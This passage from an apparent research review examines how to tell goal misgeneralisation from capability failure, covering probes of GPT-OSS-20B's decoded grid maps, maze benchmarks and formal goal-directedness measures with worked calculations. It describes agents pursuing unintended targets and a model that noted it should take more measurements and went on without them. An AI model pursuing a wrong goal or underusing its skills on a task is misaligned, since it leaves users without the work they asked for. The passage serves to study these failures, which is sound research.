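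The paper reports that 98.6% of moves on open grids are optimal on both the true grid and the decoded map, but that only 94.6% are optimal on the decoded map. These can't be shares of the same moves, because every move that is optimal on both is also optimal on the decoded map. Either the two figures were averaged differently or one of the definitions is incomplete. The recovery rates come from the same analysis, so they are best treated as approximate.

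### How much recovery to expect by chance

An inaccurate map will make some wrong moves look optimal by chance. In the invented case above, suppose the probe places the goal at random on one of the eight squares around its true position. Three of these are in row 4, and each would make the step down optimal. Probe errors unrelated to the agent's thinking would therefore make this wrong move look optimal 37.5% of the time. The chance level in the real experiment depends on the grid and the size of the probe's errors, and Arghal and colleagues don't report it.

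A recovery rate of 88.4% is far above the chance level in this example, so in grids with few walls the decoded map probably has a real connection to the agent's mistakes. The 37.4% in mazes is much harder to judge. The chance level there may be lower than in the open, because a maze has only one optimal move at each square. One can estimate the chance level by pairing each wrong move with a map whose errors are equally large but come from elsewhere, such as a different run. Arghal and colleagues have published the agent's runs and the probe's predictions, so others could do this without rerunning the model.

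Even recovery well above chance wouldn't show whether the agent was using a faulty map or a heuristic. Suppose the agent ignores walls and steps straight towards the goal. When a wall is in the way, this move is wrong in the real grid. But if the probe has missed the wall, as it does about a third of the time at most grid sizes, the same move is optimal on the decoded map and counts as recovered. The agent in the pocket behaved in a way that was ambiguous for the same reason. The published runs would help here too, because if most of the wrong moves reduce the grid distance to the goal, a distance rule explains them without any map.

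The errors that the map doesn't recover are also ambiguous. An agent can have the right target and a correct map and still fail to work out the route, which is a third possibility besides the two that Arghal and colleagues contrast, an inaccurate map and a lack of goal-directedness. This seems quite likely in a dense maze, where the model has to trace long corridors through text with little reasoning. A low recovery rate in mazes is therefore poor evidence that the agent wasn't pursuing the goal.

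### Replacing the activations

An intervention could show whether the agent uses the map that the probe reads. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers took pairs of 7-by-7 grids that required different moves and on which the model had chosen correctly. They copied activations from one grid's run into the other's and checked whether the chosen move changed. They did this at the tokens of the grid, at only the tokens that differed, and at the tokens just before and just after the reasoning.

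Copying a single layer (7, 15 or 23) never changed the move in 456 attempts, while copying all the layers at once always changed it. In a control where both grids called for the same move, the move stayed the same in all 144 attempts, so the copying didn't simply disrupt the model. Arghal and colleagues take these results to mean that the information the model uses to choose a move is spread over many layers.

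The attempts included swapping in activations from a different grid at layer 15, at the tokens before the reasoning, where the probe read its map. The model's move didn't change. This is fairly strong evidence that the decoded map doesn't control the move by itself. Edits to the activations did redirect the maze agent and the Sokoban agent, but nobody has yet done the equivalent for this model, for example by writing a wall it missed into its activations and checking whether it then goes around the wall.

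### Plans before and after reasoning

The researchers also tried to read the agent's next ten moves from the same kinds of activations. They trained a decoder, a small four-layer transformer, on 3,000 runs. It predicts all ten moves at once, because a decoder that predicted them one at a time could build a plausible route from its own earlier guesses.

The decoder predicted the next move correctly about 40% of the time before the model reasoned and more than half of the time afterward, compared with 25% for random guessing. Its accuracy for the first four moves together fell from 13% before the reasoning to 9% after it, compared with 0.4% for random guessing. Beyond about eight moves, the decoder was almost never right. Arghal and colleagues interpret these changes as a shift from a rough longer plan to the choice of the next move.

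Beating random guessing doesn't show that there is a plan. The activations contain roughly where the agent and the goal are, and agents often go straight for several squares. A decoder that could extract only that the goal was to the right could predict "right" four times and do much better than the 0.4% expected from random guessing. Because the decoder has four layers, it could also compute part of a route itself, which the tiny probes used on the Sokoban agent could hardly do. A decoder trained on the grid itself, or only on the positions of the agent and the goal, would show how much the model's activations add.

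Low accuracy on long sequences doesn't show that the model lacks a plan, either. The model reasons again before every move, and its answers vary somewhat at random, so it may drop a plan that the decoder read correctly. A separate probe estimated the number of steps to the goal with an average error of about three, which suggests that the activations contain at least rough information about the distance to the goal.

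### Other language models

GPT-OSS-20B is a small model by the standards of 2026, and it was reasoning at low effort. No one appears to have repeated the decoded-map analysis on a stronger model. Outsiders can't probe models whose weights are secret, so the evidence on those models is only about behaviour, and it varies a great deal with the form of the task.

In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial models text mazes of 5 by 5 to 9 by 9 squares and asked for the whole route at once. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 86% of the smallest mazes when the prompt listed which squares were connected, but only 34% when it showed the maze as rows of symbols, much like the grids given to GPT-OSS-20B. Gemini could evidently find routes of that length, so a good part of the difficulty must have been in working out the connections from the symbols, which would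 be capability loss. But Li and colleagues also found models getting lost after following the shortest straight-line distance and ignoring the walls, as in heuristic navigation.

More recent models do much better when they have enough tokens to reason. In *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 96% of picture mazes, GPT-5.4 solved 91% and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 79%. The models translated each picture into a text grid and then listed possible paths step by step, using thousands of tokens. When a path was too long to list within the token limit, the model stopped searching. GPT-OSS-20B may fail in dense grids for a similar reason, since at low effort it has few tokens for such a search.

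In *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments*, Guruprasad, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6-27B on 50 mazes with keys, doors, switches and gates. The models saw only pictures of the maze and had to discover what each object did. They reached the goal in 6 of 150 attempts. At its closest, the median attempt was still 47.5 actions from the goal, which Guruprasad and colleagues describe as failing roughly halfway through.

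The three models also got stuck in different ways. Claude kept driving forward into walls, Kimi revisited squares, and Qwen kept turning without reaching a new square. The agent stood on a working switch in 38 of the 105 attempts that involved one, but none of the 105 ended at the goal. These models mostly failed to learn how the environment worked, so their results are weak evidence of how GPT-OSS-20B fails when it has the rules and a full text grid. In an easier preliminary version, removing the text description of the current state cut the number of solved mazes from 27 to 5 out of 45.

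Arghal and colleagues also tested grids in which many squares stayed hidden until the agent came close, and then remained visible. GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps needlessly, ran into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen, even at high reasoning effort. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, avoided the walls but made the other two mistakes. Both models reasoned almost entirely about the next step from their current square and hardly ever about where they had been. The researchers left this version out of the main study because they couldn't tell whether the failures came from a lack of skill or a lack of goal pursuit.

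Testing the skills separately would help with that problem and doesn't require access to a model's weights. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) infers a model's capabilities from subtasks and then measures how fully the model uses them in the whole task. In a grid world, the subtasks could be naming the goal's square, listing the open squares next to the agent and finding a route through a given list of connections. If a model passed all three and still walked into a dead end, a faulty map would be a much less likely explanation.

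## What measures of behaviour can and cannot separate

When a model's weights are secret, outsiders have to judge from its behaviour whether it failed because it had the wrong target or lacked a skill. The formal definition of goal misgeneralisation relies on such a judgement, using a test from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). *Agents and Devices* starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system by its mechanics, as we usually do with planets, and by its beliefs and goals, as we usually do with animals. It defines a "device" as a fixed mapping from inputs to outputs and an "agent" as a system that optimises some function. The test then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a system is an agent, based only on what it did.

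Langosco and colleagues apply this to a trajectory τ, the path an agent takes in the test environment. They choose a set of reward functions R and a set of fixed policies d, and give each member a prior weight η. Each reward function or policy makes some trajectories more likely than others. Averaging over each set gives two mixtures:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R), summed over all reward functions R

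p_dev(τ) = Σ p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d), summed over all policies d

Goal misgeneralisation requires a low test reward and a path that looks more goal-directed than undirected. Formally, the second condition is that p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average.

### Four walks in a grid

The researchers tried the definition on a grid of 20 by 20 squares with four moves. They counted every accessible square as a possible goal and weighted the goals equally. For each goal, they assumed an agent that makes a random move with probability ε and the best move otherwise, and they averaged over all values of ε from 0 to 1. The devices had the same kind of noise but could react only to the type of square in front of them (empty, wall, start or goal).

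Four types of walk were generated by rule, without a trained network. The first goes from a random start to the place where the goal always was in training. The second goes to that same place after the goal has moved. The third imitates a policy that has memorised one route. From an unfamiliar start, it moves at random for 50 steps unless it crosses the memorised route and can follow it. The fourth goes straight to the goal wherever it is.

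| Walk | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Published probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

A smaller number means a better prediction. If we call the two numbers A and D, and consider "agent" and "device" equally likely beforehand, the last column follows from

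p(agent | τ) = p_agt / (p_agt + p_dev) = 1 / (1 + e^(A − D)).

For the misgeneralising walk, A − D is −15.9, which makes "agent" about 8 million times as likely as "device", so the published probability of 0.9999 for "agent" is an understatement. For the capability failure, A − D is 3, which gives a probability of 0.047 instead of the published 0.0674. Rounding could explain this discrepancy, because the published value requires a difference of about 2.6, and the unrounded figures could have been, for example, 71.6 and 69.0.

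The test therefore separates the two failures, but this case was easy. Fifty random choices among four moves have a negative log-probability of 50 × ln 4, or 69.3, almost exactly the device figure. Neither mixture predicted the third walk much better than chance, and the odds favoured "device" by only about 14 to 1. The example shows that the test can distinguish purposeful movement from random movement. Partial directional behaviour is harder to identify, because the agent does move purposefully for part of the way.

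### A walk that stops halfway

Langosco and colleagues did not test a walk that stops short of the goal, so the calculation below applies their method to an invented case. Suppose the grid is open, the agent can stay put, and the goal is 16 squares to the right. The agent walks eight squares right and then stays there for eight steps.

Every square is a possible goal, including the one where the agent stopped, and an agent with that target would make all 16 of these choices. After averaging over ε, the walk has probability 0.074 under this target. Dividing by the 400 possible goals and taking the negative natural log gives A = 8.6. The intended goal predicts the first eight choices but none of the last eight, so it makes the walk about 850 million times less likely than the stopping square does. The devices also fit the walk poorly, with D = 24.1, because the square in front is empty both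 while the agent walks and while it stands still, and no fixed reaction explains both.

The test therefore favours "agent" by more than 5 million to 1 and puts almost all the probability on the stopping place as the target. Since the reward is low, the walk counts as goal misgeneralisation. But an agent with the right target whose plans fade after eight squares, like the Sokoban agent in large levels, would produce the same record.

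The result reverses if the agent stops with a wall in front of it. A device that walks when the way is clear and stays still at a wall then predicts every step, and one in 25 devices has both reactions.

| Where the agent stops | A | D | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the open | 8.6 | 24.1 | More than 0.9999 |
| In front of a wall | 8.6 | 5.8 | 0.06 |

In the second case, a planner with the right target but a wall missing from its map, as in the pocket example, would be mistaken for a set of reflexes. Neither mixture includes an agent with the right target and a specific gap in its skills. The random moves allow for carelessness only at a constant rate, but this agent is perfect for eight steps and useless afterwards.

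Suppose we add a third mixture of 20 agents that head for the intended goal but each stop after a different number of steps, from 1 to 20. The agent that stops after eight steps predicts the open-grid walk as well as the wrong target does, but it is one of 20 hypotheses instead of one of 400. The odds would now favour capability loss over a wrong target by 20 to 1. This ratio is not evidence that the agent has lost a skill, because it comes entirely from how many hypotheses we put in each mixture.

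More trials would help much more than a better choice of mixtures. The most useful trial starts the agent between its old stopping place and the goal, for example four squares short of the goal. An agent whose target is the old stopping place turns back, and an agent with a range of eight squares goes on to the goal. An agent whose target is "eight squares to the right of the start" walks past the goal, provided touching it doesn't end the attempt.

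Trials from many starting points also help, but only if the analysis requires one target to explain all of them. The definition averages over trajectories, and each trajectory has its own mixture, so ten walks that stop in ten different places could each count as the pursuit of a different goal. If the analysis requires a single target square, that square can explain at most one of the ten stops.

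Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over objectives is hard to choose and that the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments. The devices in their grid were also very simple and couldn't observe the agent's position. A rule such as "reduce the distance to the goal" needs that position, so in open space the test would count an agent that follows this rule as goal-directed.

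### Scoring how well a goal predicts the moves

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score instead of a choice between two classes. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), asks how much better a candidate utility function U predicts an agent's choices than random guessing does. For a decision between k options, it is

MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(a | s) − log(1/k)],

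where E is the average over the agent's own choices. The model policy π_β chooses an action with a probability proportional to e^(βU). At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches perfect play, so the measure allows for different levels of competence. For a series of decisions, the terms add up, and U is replaced by a value that takes later steps into account.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. Reaching the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1. The best-fitting β is ln 2, at which the model policy also chooses the cheese 80% of the time. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and so does a mouse that always avoids it, because β can be negative.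 One proposal is to add a minus sign to the scores of policies that do worse than random.

If we don't know the utility function, we can take the highest score over a class of possible ones. MacDermott and colleagues tested this score and the score for the true reward in a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top edge. As they made a policy more random, both scores fell towards zero. They then enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four in each direction and scored the optimal policy at each size. The true-reward score fell because more policies do well by accident when the goal is larger. The unknown-utility score stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, and a narrower utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its moves well.

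The same thing would happen with the walk that stops halfway. If the class includes a function that rewards only the stopping place, that function fits best. One of the paper's theorems shows why even a successful agent can seem to aim for a place along its route. If earlier decisions affect the final outcome only through an intermediate state, they appear at least as directed towards that state as towards the outcome. In the grid, the first eight moves affect the rest of the walk only through where the agent is after eight steps, so they will look at least as much like an attempt to reach that square as an attempt to reach the goal.

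The score also depends on the variables we choose. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if its goal is defined as taking the actions it takes. When the environment changes, two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and they therefore spend their time in different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a true goal, unlike a spurious one, should keep predicting behaviour well when the environment changes, but they leave this to later work.

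### Comparing performance with measured skill

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* deals with skill more directly, by measuring it separately. If R is the return on a task, the score is

GD = (actual R − random R) / (best R possible with the agent's skills − random R).

One task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, with some error each time. Two blocks picked at random make a 15 cm tower on average. Suppose a model's accuracy in a separate measuring task implies that it could reach 18 cm, but it actually reaches 16.5 cm. It beat the random average by 1.5 cm when it could have beaten it by 3 cm, so its score is 1.5 / 3, or 0.5. A model scores 1 if it builds the tallest tower its skills allow, even if a taller one was possible.

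The researchers tested eight models from 2023 to 2025 and found that most didn't fully use their skills. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat but didn't close the gap. On another task that combined planning and building, no model performed perfectly, but two scored very high because they did about as well as their separate skills predicted.

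This method improves on judging by success alone, which, as Arghal and colleagues point out, confuses a lack of skill with a lack of goal-directedness. But it assumes that the model can readily work out how to combine the subtasks, and they warn that otherwise a low score could reflect poor planning. In the open grid, a natural subtask is a walk of eight squares. The agent that stops halfway may complete every such walk, and two of them would cover the whole distance, so the formula would give it a low score for goal-directedness. If the agent's plans fade after eight squares, that score would be wrong, because planning a longer route is a separate skill that the short walks don't test.

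The method also measures only how directed a model is towards the goal in its prompt. The researchers note that a low score can mean the model was pursuing something else, such as keeping its answer short.

### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Hägele and colleagues avoid having to name the agent's target or list its skills. Their split of errors into bias, which repeats across attempts, and variance, which doesn't, also gives a single score:

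error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = total variance / total error

An error-incoherence of 0 means that the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 means that its mistakes are entirely inconsistent. In the experiments, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took, across science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. Differences in difficulty don't fully explain this, because the longer half of the answers to each question was more inconsistent than the shorter half, with similar accuracy. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

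The split doesn't match the difference between target and skill. The pocket example showed that an error can repeat without a wrong target. An agent can also have a wrong target without repeating an error, as a hypothetical corridor shows. The goal is at square 16, and we measure error as the squared distance from there to the square where the agent ends.

| Agent | Ends at | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
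|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right target, plans fade after eight squares | 8 every time | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| Target is square 8 | 8 every time | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks square 8 or 24 at random, then goes there | 8 or 24 | 0 | 64 | 1 |

The first two agents are indistinguishable. The third competently pursues a wrong target on every attempt, but its errors are as inconsistent as possible.

Hägele and colleagues propose splitting the bias further into two gaps. The first is between the model's average behaviour and the training objective, and the second is between the training objective and what the designers intended. This helps to identify badly specified rewards. In goal misgeneralisation, however, the reward is correct, so the whole error falls into the first gap, along with any failure of skill that happens the same way each time.

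### The same behaviour with opposite choices

Predicting a failure from behaviour in training is even harder than explaining one that has already happened, even if we know what the agent maximises. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes a competent system that maximises a known quantity and correctly predicts the effects of each of its decisions in the training environment. It then asks which decisions an observer can rule out after the environment changes.

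In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and the outcome also depends on the patient's blood pressure. After training, the AI treats patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a healthy level. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models of the world that predict identical results in training. The percentages below, calculated from their equations, give the chance of a good outcome.

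| Treatment | In training (both models) | After the change, first model | After the change, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| 1 | 60% | 80% | 40% |

An AI with either model prefers treatment 1 in training. After the change, an AI with the first model still prefers it, but an AI with the second switches to treatment 0. The models make different predictions for patients whose blood pressure would not have been healthy without the drug, and the training data contain no information about that.

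The paper's first theorem gives the exact condition for ruling out a decision. In this simple case, with z for healthy blood pressure, an observer can rule out treatment 0 only if

P₁(good outcome and z) > P₀(good outcome and z) + 1 − P₀(z),

where the subscripts refer to the treatments. The left side is the worst result that treatment 1 could have after the change, and the right side is the best that treatment 0 could have. The numbers are 0.4 and 0.2 + 0.6, so the condition fails. It is easier to meet when z was common in training, because the last part, 1 − P₀(z), is then small.

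If the new value almost never occurred in training, the left side is close to 0 and the right side is close to 1, so the observer cannot rule anything out. Placing the coin in the middle of a CoinRun level was such a change. Knowing that an agent always reached the coin in training, and even that it wanted the coin, would not have been enough to predict what it would do there.

The theorem limits what an observer can infer from old behaviour, and the observer can avoid this limit by testing the agent under the new conditions. The theorem also assumes that the agent is competent. If the agent may have lost skills as well, even more kinds of behaviour remain possible.

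### Vague goals and unreachable ones

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) question whether there is any fact to measure. They imagine a mouse looking for cheese in a grid that contains none. All of its strategies are equally good, so searching looks the same as wandering. MacDermott and colleagues' score is zero here, since the mouse can't affect whether it gets cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get in this grid, so it doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. In their second example, a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, and whether the mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how we set up the model.

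Their objection about vague goals matters more for agents that stop short of the goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. Adding a condition produces a narrower goal that fits the same behaviour, as with the nearest goal squares in the cliff experiment. "Get to the goal" and "get within eight squares of the goal" differ in the same way.

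Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure and only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. The first claim seems too strong. The choice of candidate goals does affect every score in this section, but when two candidates predict different moves, a trial can distinguish them. Starting the agent four squares from the goal distinguishes the two goals just mentioned, because only an agent trying to reach the goal itself has a reason to move. Their argument is more convincing when no available trial separates the candidates, or when nobody has specified the intended goal precisely enough to say what counts as reaching it.

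They also describe two mice competing for the same cheese. If one moves away from it, the other has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or just bad at following a scent. More observations may not settle this quickly, since a bluffing mouse has a reason to behave like an incompetent one.

Another problem is that choosing a target can require skill. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studies agents that plan by imagining states they could aim for. Some of those states are impossible, and others can no longer occur. In one example, an agent can pick up a sword and a shield in either order. Once it has the sword, it can't reach a state where it has only the shield, but it may remember that state from an earlier attempt and aim for it. Zhao calls this delusional planning and adds an evaluator that learns to estimate whether the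 agent can reach a proposed target and rejects targets it estimates to be unreachable.

An agent that sets off for the impossible state has a bad target because it misjudged what it could reach. Having a bad target resembles goal misgeneralisation, but Zhao argues that judging what is reachable depends on the agent's capabilities. Better judgement therefore reduces both kinds of failure that Langosco and colleagues distinguish. The Heist agent that chased pictures of keys it already had may be a similar case.

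An agent could also stop halfway because it makes the opposite mistake and wrongly judges the goal to be out of reach. It may then settle for a nearer target and competently go there. In that case it has the wrong immediate target because it failed at another skill, judging what it can reach. Researchers could test this in Zhao's agents by replacing the evaluator with a correct one and checking whether the agent then continues to the goal. An ordinary policy network has no separate evaluator to replace, so they would first have to find where, if anywhere, it makes this judgement.
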